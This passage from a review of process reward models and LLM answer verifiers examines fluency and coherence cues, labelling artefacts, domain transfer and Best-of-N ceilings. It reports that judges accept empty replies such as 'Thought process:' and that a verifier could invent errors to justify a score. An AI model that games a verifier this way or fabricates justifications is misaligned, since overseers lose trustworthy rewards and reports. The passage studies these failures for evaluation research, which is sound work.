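The edits that preserve meaning changed the average score by only 0.01 to 0.04. Changing numbers had the largest effect on both verifiers. The two differed most on the injected assumption, which lowered a solution's score by 0.78 with Qwen's verifier and only 0.15 with Skywork's.

The paper's text and table disagree about swapped questions. According to the text, Skywork's verifier reliably penalises the mismatch, with the distribution of score changes peaking at about −0.8, while Qwen's largely misses it. In the table, however, Qwen's verifier has the larger average fall. The table's figures for Skywork, a mean change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, are also incompatible with the text, because they imply that at most 15% of the solutions lost 0.8 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution.

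Skywork's figures for swapped and removed questions are also identical, which may be a coincidence or a slip in the table. A caption in the appendix also describes Qwen's verifier as missing injected assumptions, which conflicts with the mean of −0.78. Until someone reruns the test or corrects the paper, it is unclear which verifier better detects a swapped question.

### How far the missed errors support the conclusion

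Tiwari and colleagues base their conclusion on the finding that scores hardly change when the wording changes but do not fall reliably when the logic breaks. Only the missed errors count against these models, since a good verifier should ignore rewording.

None of the eight edits was meant to make the writing less fluent, so a verifier that measured only fluency would have given nearly the same score after each one. The scores from Qwen's verifier clearly changed. Its response to injected assumptions was close to all or nothing, with many solutions losing a full point and many others losing almost nothing. If every change had been either 0 or −1, the mean of −0.78 would imply that it missed 22% of the cases. That is a high rate for such a blatant edit, but a verifier that measured only fluency would have missed nearly all of them.

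Skywork's fall of 0.15 looks worse, but this may be partly because its score estimates the chance that a solution will reach the right answer. In the paper's example, the edit inserts an assumption about a and b and leaves the rest of the solution unchanged. If no later step uses the assumption, the final answer is still right, and there is little reason for the estimate to fall. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built on difficult open-ended mathematics, criticises step verifiers in general on this point.

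The starting scores matter too, because a score cannot fall below zero. Qwen's scores fell by 0.85 on average when numbers were changed, so those solutions must have started at an average of at least 0.85. Skywork's largest average fall was 0.45, so its solutions may have started much lower. A drop of 0.15 is 30% of a score of 0.5 but 16% of a score of 0.95. Tiwari and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

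The researchers' check of the edits also had a gap. GPT-4o confirmed that each injected assumption was present, but the researchers inspected by hand only the pairs whose score moved by more than 0.5. This excluded the missed errors, which are the pairs whose score barely moved. Some of the injected assumptions may have been harmless.

Testing fluency directly would require a ninth edit that makes sound reasoning clumsy or ungrammatical without changing any step. If the score fell, it would depend partly on fluency. Tiwari and colleagues also cite gradient-based attacks and training runs in which scores rose although the reasoning did not improve, but those tests were designed to find weaknesses and do not show how a verifier scores ordinary fluent mistakes.

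### Scoring a solution without its question

A coherent solution can still rest on a misreading of the question. The faulty solution to Tim's cable problem used 10 dollars as the combined price of Hulu and Disney Plus instead of the price of each. Every later calculation followed correctly from that price, so only a comparison with the question exposes the mistake.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much verifiers depend on the question. They altered the input to a Skywork step verifier with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how much each score changed, using 32 solutions per question. Removing the question generally changed the scores least, substituting another problem's question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question changed them most, especially on GSM8K. When the researchers cut parts of the solution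 instead, the scores changed most when only the boxed answer was left. They recorded the size of each change but not whether the score rose or fell.

Their Best-of-N tests are more informative, because they show whether the verifier still picks good solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over MATH500, GSM8K and two harder sets. The Skywork verifiers chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama verifiers among 8 solutions from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model. (For the larger Skywork verifier, the last two figures are recalculated, because the averages printed in the paper do not match the four scores behind them.)

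| Verifier | One answer, no verifier | Full input | Question removed | Another problem's question | Second half of steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Llama, judges whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama, judges steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

Removing the question barely reduced the Skywork verifiers' gain, but that gain was only two or three points to begin with. The Llama verifiers had added 8 to 10 points and lost roughly a quarter of that gain without the question, so most of their benefit came from the solution alone.

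Xu and colleagues conclude that these models reward coherence instead of checking whether the reasoning solves the problem. A less damning explanation is that a solution usually reveals most of its question. Someone who reads "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back" can guess the problem and check the addition without seeing the question. A small drop in performance when the question is removed therefore does not show that the verifier ignores the question when it is present.

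The swapped questions are evidence that the verifiers do use the question. When given another problem's question, both Llama verifiers chose solutions that were worse than a single answer taken without selection. A verifier that ignored the question would have done equally well with the wrong question and with no question. Perhaps the verifiers chose badly because some candidate solutions had strayed from the real problem and happened to fit the wrong question better.

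The models react strongly to changed numbers, as a verifier should. If the question says 8 miles, a solution that uses 3 miles is wrong. Xu and colleagues treat this reaction as a sign that the models check for consistency, but a solution must be consistent with the question to be correct.

Their results suggest that much of the score depends on whether the steps fit together. This would leave verifiers prone to missing mistakes like the one about Tim's subscriptions, where the solution is internally consistent but departs from the question in one phrase. Researchers could test this by collecting solutions that misread the question and scoring them with and without the question. A verifier that uses the question well should give these solutions lower scores when the question is included, but should not lower its scores for sound solutions.

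Tiwari and colleagues' result is consistent with this. Removing the questions lowered Skywork's scores by 0.20 on average, but the ranking of candidates for a problem stays the same if they all lose about the same amount.

### Lenient and strict verifiers on PRMBench

*PRMBench* covers many more kinds of error. Its creators took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert specific errors, such as a step that contradicts an earlier one, a theorem that does not apply, or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved more than 92% of the changes.

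*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports how often recent verifiers accept correct steps and reject wrong ones on this benchmark. The table adds two models from the original paper. The last column is the sum of the two rates minus 100. It is 0 for a verifier that guesses at random, however often it accepts steps, and 100 for a perfect one.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) | Sum minus 100 |
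|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 | 26 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 17 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0 | 13.0 | 8 |
| ThinkPRM-7B (generative) | 83.3 | 50.9 | 34 |
| GenPRM-7B (generative) | 52.3 | 73.9 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9 | 58.2 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking, prompted | 89.0 | 49.8 | 39 |

By the measure in the last column, Qwen's verifier and GenPRM-7B separate correct steps from wrong ones equally well, but Qwen's errs toward accepting steps and GenPRM-7B toward rejecting them. Qwen's verifier looks easy to fool because it accepts more than two thirds of the wrong steps. GenPRM-7B rejects most of the wrong steps, but also nearly half of the correct ones. A different cutoff might remove much of this difference.

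Skywork's 7-billion-parameter verifier scores 65.1 overall in the benchmark's main table but 36.2 in another, where it accepts 30.1% of correct steps and rejects 79.7% of wrong ones. The paper does not explain the difference, but a change in the cutoff for accepting a step could produce it.

The labels are another reason for caution. *PRMBench* counts redundant and circular steps as wrong, and these make up about 27% of the steps it labels wrong. If Qwen's verifier accepted all of them, it would have rejected about 42% of the remaining wrong steps, compared with 30.7% overall, and still missed more than half.

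One of the benchmark's own examples shows that steps labeled wrong can be true but irrelevant. The problem asks for a product of four terms, the first of which is 1 + cos(π/8). The solution correctly reduces this to a product of squared sines, then introduces the formula for a *sum* of sines. The formula is true and the next two steps apply it correctly, but the benchmark labels these steps wrong because the sum is irrelevant. A verifier that accepts them may not have been misled by fluent writing. Two steps later, the solution replaces 2 sin(π/4) cos(π/8) with √2, which is false. Math-Shepherd's verifier barely distinguished the two kinds of step, giving the true formula 78.5 out of 100 and the false value 73.8.

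The scores by error type offer little support for the idea that a confident tone hides mistakes. On a scale where guessing earns 50, Qwen's verifier scored 78.5 on false statements made with unwarranted confidence, its best result in any category that contains errors. It had more trouble with missing conditions, where it scored 57.6. The confident errors may simply have been easier to find.

Newer and larger models do better but have not solved the problem. *Hard2Verify* found that weaker verifiers performed badly because they marked nearly every step as correct. *LeanPRM* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, and their mean accuracy on exact step labels ranged from 71.7% to 80.3%. *LeanPRM* trains its own verifier with a reward that multiplies the share of correct steps accepted by the share of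 wrong steps rejected. A verifier that labels every step "correct" therefore gets no reward on a proof that contains both correct and wrong steps.

### Lack of skill and reliance on a cue

A verifier relies on fluency only if fluent wording itself raises its scores. A list of missed errors cannot show this, because a verifier may also accept a wrong step for reasons that don't involve superficial cues. The mathematics may be too difficult for it, or it may have learned to accept steps when uncertain because most steps in its training data were correct.

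To separate these causes, researchers would need four versions of the same step: correct and polished, correct and clumsy, wrong and polished, and wrong and clumsy. In Tim's problem, the polished error might read "Hulu and Disney Plus together cost 10 dollars, less 20%, which is 8 dollars", and the clumsy one "hulu disney 10, take off 20%, so 8". In the invented scores below, two verifiers both accept the polished error.

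| Version of the step (invented scores) | Verifier that lacks the skill | Verifier that relies on polish |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, polished | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Sound, clumsy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Faulty, polished | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Faulty, clumsy | 0.80 | 0.30 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the verifier in the right-hand column can detect the error when the writing is clumsy but misses it when the writing is polished. We need the version with sound reasoning and clumsy writing to show that this verifier does not simply reject bad writing. The other verifier gives every version the same score, so the quality of the prose does not affect it. It would need to learn the mathematics to tell sound reasoning from unsound.

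The wording of a chain of reasoning must not reveal to the verifier whether the reasoning is correct. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) shows one way to ensure this. It turns correct and erroneous chains of logic into English by the same procedure, and it prompts the language model to avoid telltale words such as "mistake" and "unsupported" in the text that the verifier will read.

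Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, came close to the full design. They had Llama-3-70B write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, then insert a plausible error, such as a flipped sign, into the middle of half of the solutions. In a manual check of 200 faulty solutions, 98% had kept the original style and format. The researchers then edited both sound and faulty solutions and measured how well the scores still tracked correctness. Each edit added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition", reordered steps where the logic allowed it, or inserted steps that repeated earlier ones.

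| Verifier | Correlation with correctness, unedited | Confident phrases added | Steps reordered | Restatements inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.419 | 0.399 | 0.345 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.392 | 0.297 | 0.364 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.385 | 0.346 | 0.302 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.370 | 0.229 | 0.253 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 0.340 | 0.334 | 0.326 | 0.330 |
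| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.159 |

The correlations were modest before any edit, even though the sound and faulty solutions read alike. Adding confident phrases lowered them by at most 0.02. This suggests that the problem is the verifiers' lack of skill more than their susceptibility to confident wording. Fluency in general could still mislead them, because the solutions were fluent to begin with and no edit made them clumsy.

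Order and repetition had a larger effect. Math-Shepherd's correlation fell from 0.381 to 0.229 when the steps were reordered. Some of this drop may be justified, since annotators who reviewed a sample found that reordering had damaged the reasoning in 11.3% of cases. The effect of restatements depends partly on averaging the step scores.

These results may differ from the tiny changes that Tiwari and colleagues measured because the studies used different edits and measures. Tiwari and colleagues reordered sentences within a step, while Shihab and colleagues moved whole steps. With the confident phrases, 13.9% of the solutions gained more than a tenth of their original score from Qwen's verifier. By this measure, a faulty solution that rises from 0.05 to 0.06 counts. Many solutions can make such gains even when the average change is close to zero.

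### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative verifier that explains its verdicts can reject a flawed answer by pointing to something that is not a flaw, and accuracy figures do not reveal this error. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this for judges that compare two responses to general requests. They split expert annotators' explanations into single reasons, such as "exceeds the length limit", and calculated how many of these reasons each judge also gave.

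In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. One response left out the name and exceeded the limit, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both correctly chose the other. o3 gave three of the four reasons that experts had given, but o3-mini gave none of them. It cited the better response's emoji, clear labels and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking their length. It chose correctly because these superficial cues happened to favor the better response.

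Over the whole test, the two models chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's agreement with the experts' reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best models matched only about 40% of those reasons. A low figure does not always mean bad judgment, because a judge can have good reasons that the experts did not mention. A written explanation also may not show what produced the verdict, since a model can decide first and justify the decision afterwards.

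Training the judge on verdicts alone made its explanations worse. Agreement with the experts' reasons fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of its reasons that consisted of praise for one response, with no comparison to the other, rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, and reasons based only on format, length or tone also became more common. When Wang and colleagues rewarded correct reasons as well as correct verdicts, agreement rose to 37.2%.

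*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a verifier to predict the scores that experts gave to mathematical proofs. The verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing errors to justify it. The developers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors exist and whether they warrant the score.

Two benchmarks grade verifiers on whether they find the actual errors in a proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares the issues a verifier reports with an expert's annotations, and does not let the verifier regrade the proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has GPT-5.5 reduce each known error to one specific defect, such as a missing condition or a misapplied theorem. A verifier gets credit only if it identifies that defect, so it gets none for rejecting a flawed proof because of a gap that doesn't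 exist.

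## Why verifiers learn these cues and where the cues stop working

Suppose that 73% of the steps in a verifier's training data are valid, and that the word "therefore" appears in 90% of the valid steps and 30% of the invalid ones. A verifier could ignore the mathematics and accept only the steps that contain the word. It would correctly accept 65.7% of all steps (0.73 × 0.9) and correctly reject 18.9% (0.27 × 0.7), so it would be right 84.6% of the time.

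The same verifier then judges solutions by another model, which writes "therefore" in 90% of both its valid and invalid steps. Only 40% of its steps are valid. The verifier's accuracy falls to 42%, and its false positive rate rises from 30% to 90%. The table separates the two differences between the old and new data.

| Data (invented example) | Valid steps (%) | Valid steps with the word (%) | Invalid steps with the word (%) | Accuracy (%) | FPR (%) |
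|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 73 | 90 | 30 | 84.6 | 30 |
| Fewer valid steps | 40 | 90 | 30 | 78.0 | 30 |
| Word equally common in both kinds | 73 | 90 | 90 | 68.4 | 90 |
| Both changes | 40 | 90 | 90 | 42.0 | 90 |

The lower share of valid steps reduces accuracy somewhat but leaves the false positive rate at 30%. The rate rises to 90% only because the word is no longer linked to validity. Testing the verifier on new steps from the training source would not reveal the problem, because the link still holds there.

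### Mostly valid steps, mostly failed solutions

The 73% in the example matches PRM800K, a real dataset in which Agrawal and colleagues count 73.1% of the steps as correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions. The share of correct solutions is lower because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong, even if every step before it is right. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found about 91% of the steps sound, so the share of correct steps depends on which steps one counts.

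Labelling rules widen this gap. For *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a large model check 84,098 solutions to college-level questions and mark the first bad step in each faulty one. They then discarded everything after that step, so each of the 47,163 faulty solutions contributes exactly one wrong step. As a result, 90.3% of the steps in the dataset are correct, although only 43.9% of the solutions are.

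Discarding the rest of a faulty solution after its first mistake also means that the verifier never sees a step that follows a mistake during training, though a long chain of reasoning may contain many such steps. Yang and colleagues blamed this gap when two step-level verifiers rejected many correct steps. Zhang and colleagues cut their training solutions in the same way, to avoid confusing the model.

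Imbalance alone makes a verifier lenient without making it learn a cue. In the invented example, a verifier that cannot judge steps does best by scoring every step 0.73, so it accepts them all at a cutoff of 0.5. Its average penalty under the usual loss (cross-entropy, the −log r and −log(1 − r) of the first section) is 0.58. If the verifier can detect the word "therefore", it can score steps with the word at 0.89 and steps without it at 0.28, which lowers the average penalty to 0.41.

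Training favors the cue because it helps predict whether the reasoning is correct. If a verifier could check the mathematics reliably, its training penalty would already be close to zero, and the cue would add almost nothing. Verifiers are therefore most likely to rely on such cues where checking is hard to learn.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that cross-entropy makes the leniency worse because it scores each step separately and never compares a correct step with a wrong one in the same place. Their method, PRISM, trains on such pairs. But comparison removes a cue only if the two steps in a pair share it. If valid and invalid steps were paired at random, at the rates in the example, the word would appear only in the valid step in 63% of pairs and only in the invalid step in 3%. Ranking by the word would put the valid step first in 80% of pairs, if ties count as coin tosses.

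The number of models used to generate the training solutions also matters. Zhang and colleagues sampled their training solutions from Qwen's mathematics models, and Zeng and colleagues took all of theirs from Llama-3.1-8B. A feature that accompanies mistakes in one model's solutions may be unrelated to mistakes in another's. For example, length signals errors much more strongly in DeepSeek-R1's solutions than in Qwen3's.

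### Labels that measure something else

Labels can also be systematically wrong, and the verifier learns the pattern in the errors. For example, labeling steps by sampling continuations marks a bad step as correct whenever one continuation recovers from it.

The first section compared the average scores of verifiers trained on different label sources. The table below breaks down the ProcessBench results by problem set, with the two easier sets first. Each cell gives the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier located the first error, followed by the share of sound solutions it accepted. The last row shows the large model that supplied the verdicts for the third row.

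| Source of step labels | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | Omni-MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 |
| Continuations (new data) | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
| Verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |
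| Qwen2.5-72B itself, prompted as a judge | 62.8 / 96.9 | 46.3 / 93.1 | 38.7 / 92.6 | 36.6 / 90.9 |

On grade-school problems, the verifier trained on the new continuation data found more errors than the one trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, it found only 12.1% of errors, while the verifier trained on human labels found 29.8%. The human labels covered only MATH problems, so familiarity with the harder sets cannot explain that verifier's advantage.

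The same continuation-trained verifier also rejected most sound solutions on OlympiadBench, and its training labels may be responsible. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step. If each continuation from a sound step on a hard problem has a one in twenty chance of success, all eight fail 66% of the time, and the step is labelled wrong. A verifier could then reduce its training loss by treating signs of a hard problem as signs of an error. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits another of their results. Verifiers became worse when a step needed more than one successful continuation to be labelled correct, and this stricter rule would mislabel more sound steps on hard problems.

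The weakness is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, of which ProcessBench contains 521. Judging by the percentages Zhang and colleagues report, a verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the error in about 19 of these, and one trained on human labels did so in about 174. Their final 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained only on examples where continuations and a larger model agreed, located it in about 290. These verifiers seem to rely on a right final answer much as they would on a superficial cue, although it is not a feature of wording.

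A verifier trained on a larger model's labels inherits that model's limits. *SCAN* (2025) describes the approach as distilling the error detection of large models into smaller ones. In the table, the verifier trained on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts was even more lenient than Qwen2.5-72B itself. It found fewer errors on all four sets and accepted more of the sound solutions.

A verifier trained on another model's verdicts doesn't always inherit that model's weaknesses. The answer checker Multi-sub RM was trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, yet it rejects nearly all the empty replies, such as a lone colon, that Qwen2.5-72B accepts. Its training data presumably included no verdicts on such replies, so the weaknesses a verifier inherits depend on which texts its teacher labels.

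Such labels can be fragile. Zeng and colleagues sampled solutions to 30 questions and checked the larger model's verdicts by hand. They agreed with 83% of the verdicts that passed a solution and 70% of those that found an error. The model had been given the correct answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. Without these, it passed almost none of the solutions it had passed before, and agreement on that group fell from 83% to 7%. A verifier trained on these labels never sees the correct answer, so it has to predict judgments that depended on information it lacks.

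### One empty reply on five sets of questions

A lack of subject knowledge could explain why a verifier misjudges other replies to new problems, but not why it accepts empty ones, because rejecting a colon requires no mathematics, law or biology. Zhao and colleagues used the same ten replies on all five test sets and kept each judge's prompt fixed, so only the questions and reference answers changed. The first row of the table covers a single reply, and the other rows average over all ten.

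| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR (%) | NaturalReasoning (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier, "Thought process:" only | 17.3 | 26.7 | 37.9 | 55.2 | 87.0 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 |
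| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" five times as often on AIME as on Multi-subject RLVR. The form of the reference answer cannot fully explain this, because the rate was also more than twice as high on AIME as on GSM8K, and both have plain numbers as answers.

Problem difficulty does not explain the pattern either. Claude 4 Sonnet made more errors on harder mathematics, while o1's error rate fell from 17.6% on GSM8K to 0.4% on the harder AIME. The hypothesis that large judges solve the problem themselves predicts more errors on easy problems, which fits o1 but not Claude.

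The most effective reply also varies between question sets. General-Verifier accepted a blank space more often than "Thought process:" on GSM8K (53.4% versus 37.9%) and MATH (66.8% versus 55.2%), but less often on AIME (50.5% versus 87.0%). Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 0.0% of the 6,000 Multi-subject RLVR questions but on 57.7% of the MATH problems, so testing it only on the first set would have made blank replies look harmless.

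Familiarity with the questions does not seem to fully explain when Multi-sub RM resists these cues. Its average false positive rate was 0.1% on Multi-subject RLVR, its own training domain, and 5.2% on NaturalReasoning, where it accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time. However, the rate was also near zero on all three mathematical sets.

Part of the reason may be that this judge's training data is more like the mathematics test sets than their names suggest. The training examples that Zhao and colleagues print include an insurance premium, a division of 36 by 9, and the median of some donations. GSM8K problems are much like these. AIME problems are far harder, but they also have short answers, whereas NaturalReasoning has open-ended questions. So whether a test set is "in domain" depends on which feature one compares, such as subject, difficulty or form of answer, and the judge may be sensitive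 to only one of them.

### Stronger writers, better-hidden errors

A verifier can also face an unfamiliar writer's solutions to familiar problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this with 15 language models, using each to both write and judge solutions. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions of college-level knowledge, and 901 problems in logic and other reasoning. A judge read a problem and a solution without a reference answer, checked the solution in writing, and gave a verdict.

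Judges missed a larger share of errors when stronger models wrote the solutions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 32% for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those by Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared the writers only on problems that every writer had got wrong at least once, so the trend did not arise merely because stronger writers made their few errors on different problems. It held in all three areas, for nearly all the judges, and with other prompts.

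Recognition of correct solutions changed much less and improved slightly with stronger writers. The solutions a verifier accepts can thus be correct more often when the writer is strong, even though the verifier improves accuracy less. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct solutions by either writer. If the weaker writer is right 40% of the time, 66% of the accepted solutions are correct. If the stronger writer is right 80% of the time, 82% are correct. The verifier raises accuracy by 26 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second.

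The real results follow this pattern. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. When the models writing the solutions were strong, GPT-4o was also hardly more useful as a verifier than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the missed errors to the kinds of mistakes that different models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong models are more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. When the researchers had a separate model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the stronger models' solutions.

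Coherence is a cue to correctness here, like the word "therefore." When the writers are weak, a coherent solution is usually right, so a judge can do well by looking for contradictions. This works less well with strong writers, because their wrong solutions are coherent too. The comparison does not prove that the judges rely on coherence, though, because even a judge that checks every line would find an overlooked case harder to spot than a contradiction. The judges were general language models that had not learned a cue for this task from training on correct and incorrect solutions.

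Other results from the same study suggest that the judges lacked skill. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics, balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which judges accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones) levelled off at about 65%, even for the most capable judges.

Gupta and Joshi cite the study's finding that a judge rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and in the hardest quarter, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in that working. When a judge rejects a correct solution because of its own algebra error, the failure is mathematical and doesn't depend on how the solution looks.

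*Hard2Verify* differs from ProcessBench in both the models that wrote the solutions and the difficulty of the problems. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and human experts labelled each of the 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the best open step verifiers, had an F1 of 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Some of that drop may come from stricter marking, since the experts also counted a true claim as wrong if the solution did not justify it well enough.

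In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it only at a single point. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open judge, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. The step is fluent and its calculation is correct, so a judge has to understand what a polynomial identity requires to reject it. The benchmark's creators note that judges that are better at solving hard problems generally rank higher, and suggest that verification may require some minimum level of that ability.

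Even on the same problems, some models' errors were easier to catch than others'. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own and each other's solutions, and all three, including Gemini, caught Claude's errors most easily and Gemini's least easily.

This makes it hard to quote an error rate. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published rates come from a fixed set of outputs. A rate measured on last year's models may be far too low for the solutions the verifier has to judge now.

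### Mathematics verifiers in other subjects

A new subject changes the vocabulary, the form of the argument and the facts needed to check it. Zeng and colleagues tested mathematics verifiers on multiple-choice questions from 14 college subjects. For each question, they had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 solutions and chose the final answer by majority vote, weighting each solution's vote by its verifier score.

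Weighting votes by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores beat a plain majority vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry. In biology, psychology, law, history and philosophy, the gain was at most 0.7 points. The plain vote in law was right only 36% of the time, which left plenty of room for improvement, so the verifier's scores there apparently carried almost no information about which solutions were right.

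Voting results do not show what kind of error the verifier made. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports more informative results for the 7-billion-parameter version of the same verifier on *MR-Ben*, a benchmark of model-written solutions labelled by people.

| Subject | Faulty solutions in which it found the error (%) | Sound solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.5 | 71.1 |
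| Chemistry | 26.8 | 75.1 |
| Physics | 24.4 | 71.8 |
| Medicine | 14.0 | 73.2 |
| Biology | 13.2 | 86.1 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 73.1 |

Outside mathematics, the verifier kept accepting sound solutions but missed most of the errors. In biology and medicine, an obvious explanation is that it lacked the relevant knowledge, since checking algebra doesn't reveal a false claim about an enzyme. That explanation fits logic less well, because the verifier did worst on logic questions even though they require few outside facts. Either it lacks the skill for this kind of reasoning, or it depends on signs of error that are specific to mathematical writing.

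In the same paper, further training on planning problems, which teach no biology, mainly made this verifier stricter when it checked biology solutions. It found 18.4% of errors, up from 13.2%, but accepted only 75.7% of sound solutions, down from 86.1%. F1 rose from 22.8 to 29.6 even though the acceptance rate for sound solutions fell by more than the error detection rate rose.

Zeng and colleagues came closer to separating the possible causes. They further trained two copies of a PRM800K-trained verifier on equal amounts of data from their new dataset, one on mathematics questions only and the other on questions from all 14 subjects. Both copies therefore learned the question layout and solution style, so they should have improved equally if an unfamiliar format had caused the poor results. But the copy trained on all subjects did better outside mathematics, and slightly better in mathematics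 too.

So format alone was not the problem. Mixed training could have helped by teaching facts about other subjects or by weakening cues that work only in mathematics. Another of the researchers' comparisons supports the first explanation. After the full mixed training, a verifier built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse than one built on a general Llama model. The researchers attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge, but the two base models differ in many other ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

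The 4-billion-parameter step verifier tested in *GPRM* (2026) loses less outside mathematics. On a benchmark covering several subjects, it scored 0.71 on MATH, 0.67 on college-level questions in many subjects, and 0.65 on programming. It scored only 0.58 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but general reward models with up to 340 billion parameters scored between 0.53 and 0.59 there. Because models with such different training all did badly on GPQA, the low scores are more likely due to the difficulty of the science than to a cue learned from mathematics.

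*ContextPRM* (2025) argues that existing step verifiers rely on signs of correctness specific to one subject. Its verifier learns to judge whether each step follows coherently from the ones before it, and using it to choose among solutions raised accuracy in subjects outside mathematics. Coherence may well carry over between subjects better than facts do. But the strongest solution-writing models in Zhou and colleagues' study produced wrong solutions that were coherent from the first mistake to the last line. A verifier of this kind could therefore do well in a new subject and still fail when a stronger model writes the solutions.

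## What happens when models are selected or trained against the verifier

Choosing a policy's solutions by a verifier's scores, or training the policy on those scores, favors solutions that the verifier wrongly accepts. Training can also make the policy produce such solutions more often, whereas selection can only pick from those it already produces.

### The ceiling on Best-of-N

Consider a verifier that answers only yes or no and never rejects a correct answer. The policy samples N answers to a problem, and the system picks one at random from those the verifier accepts. Let p be the share of samples that are correct and α the false positive rate. A sample is correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)α. With enough samples there is almost always an accepted answer, so accuracy tends to

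p / (p + (1 − p)α).

Suppose 30% of samples are correct (p = 0.3) and the verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers (α = 0.70). Out of every 100 samples, it accepts all 30 correct answers and 49 of the 70 wrong ones, which limits the accuracy of the chosen answer to 30/79, or 38%. Reducing α to 0.47 raises this limit to 48%.

False negatives alone do not impose such a ceiling. If a verifier accepts half of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, every accepted answer is right, and drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is accepted. The table shows the three cases. When the verifier accepts nothing, the system picks one of the rejected answers at random.

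| Verifier (invented example, p = 0.3) | Accuracy, N = 1 (%) | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 32 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
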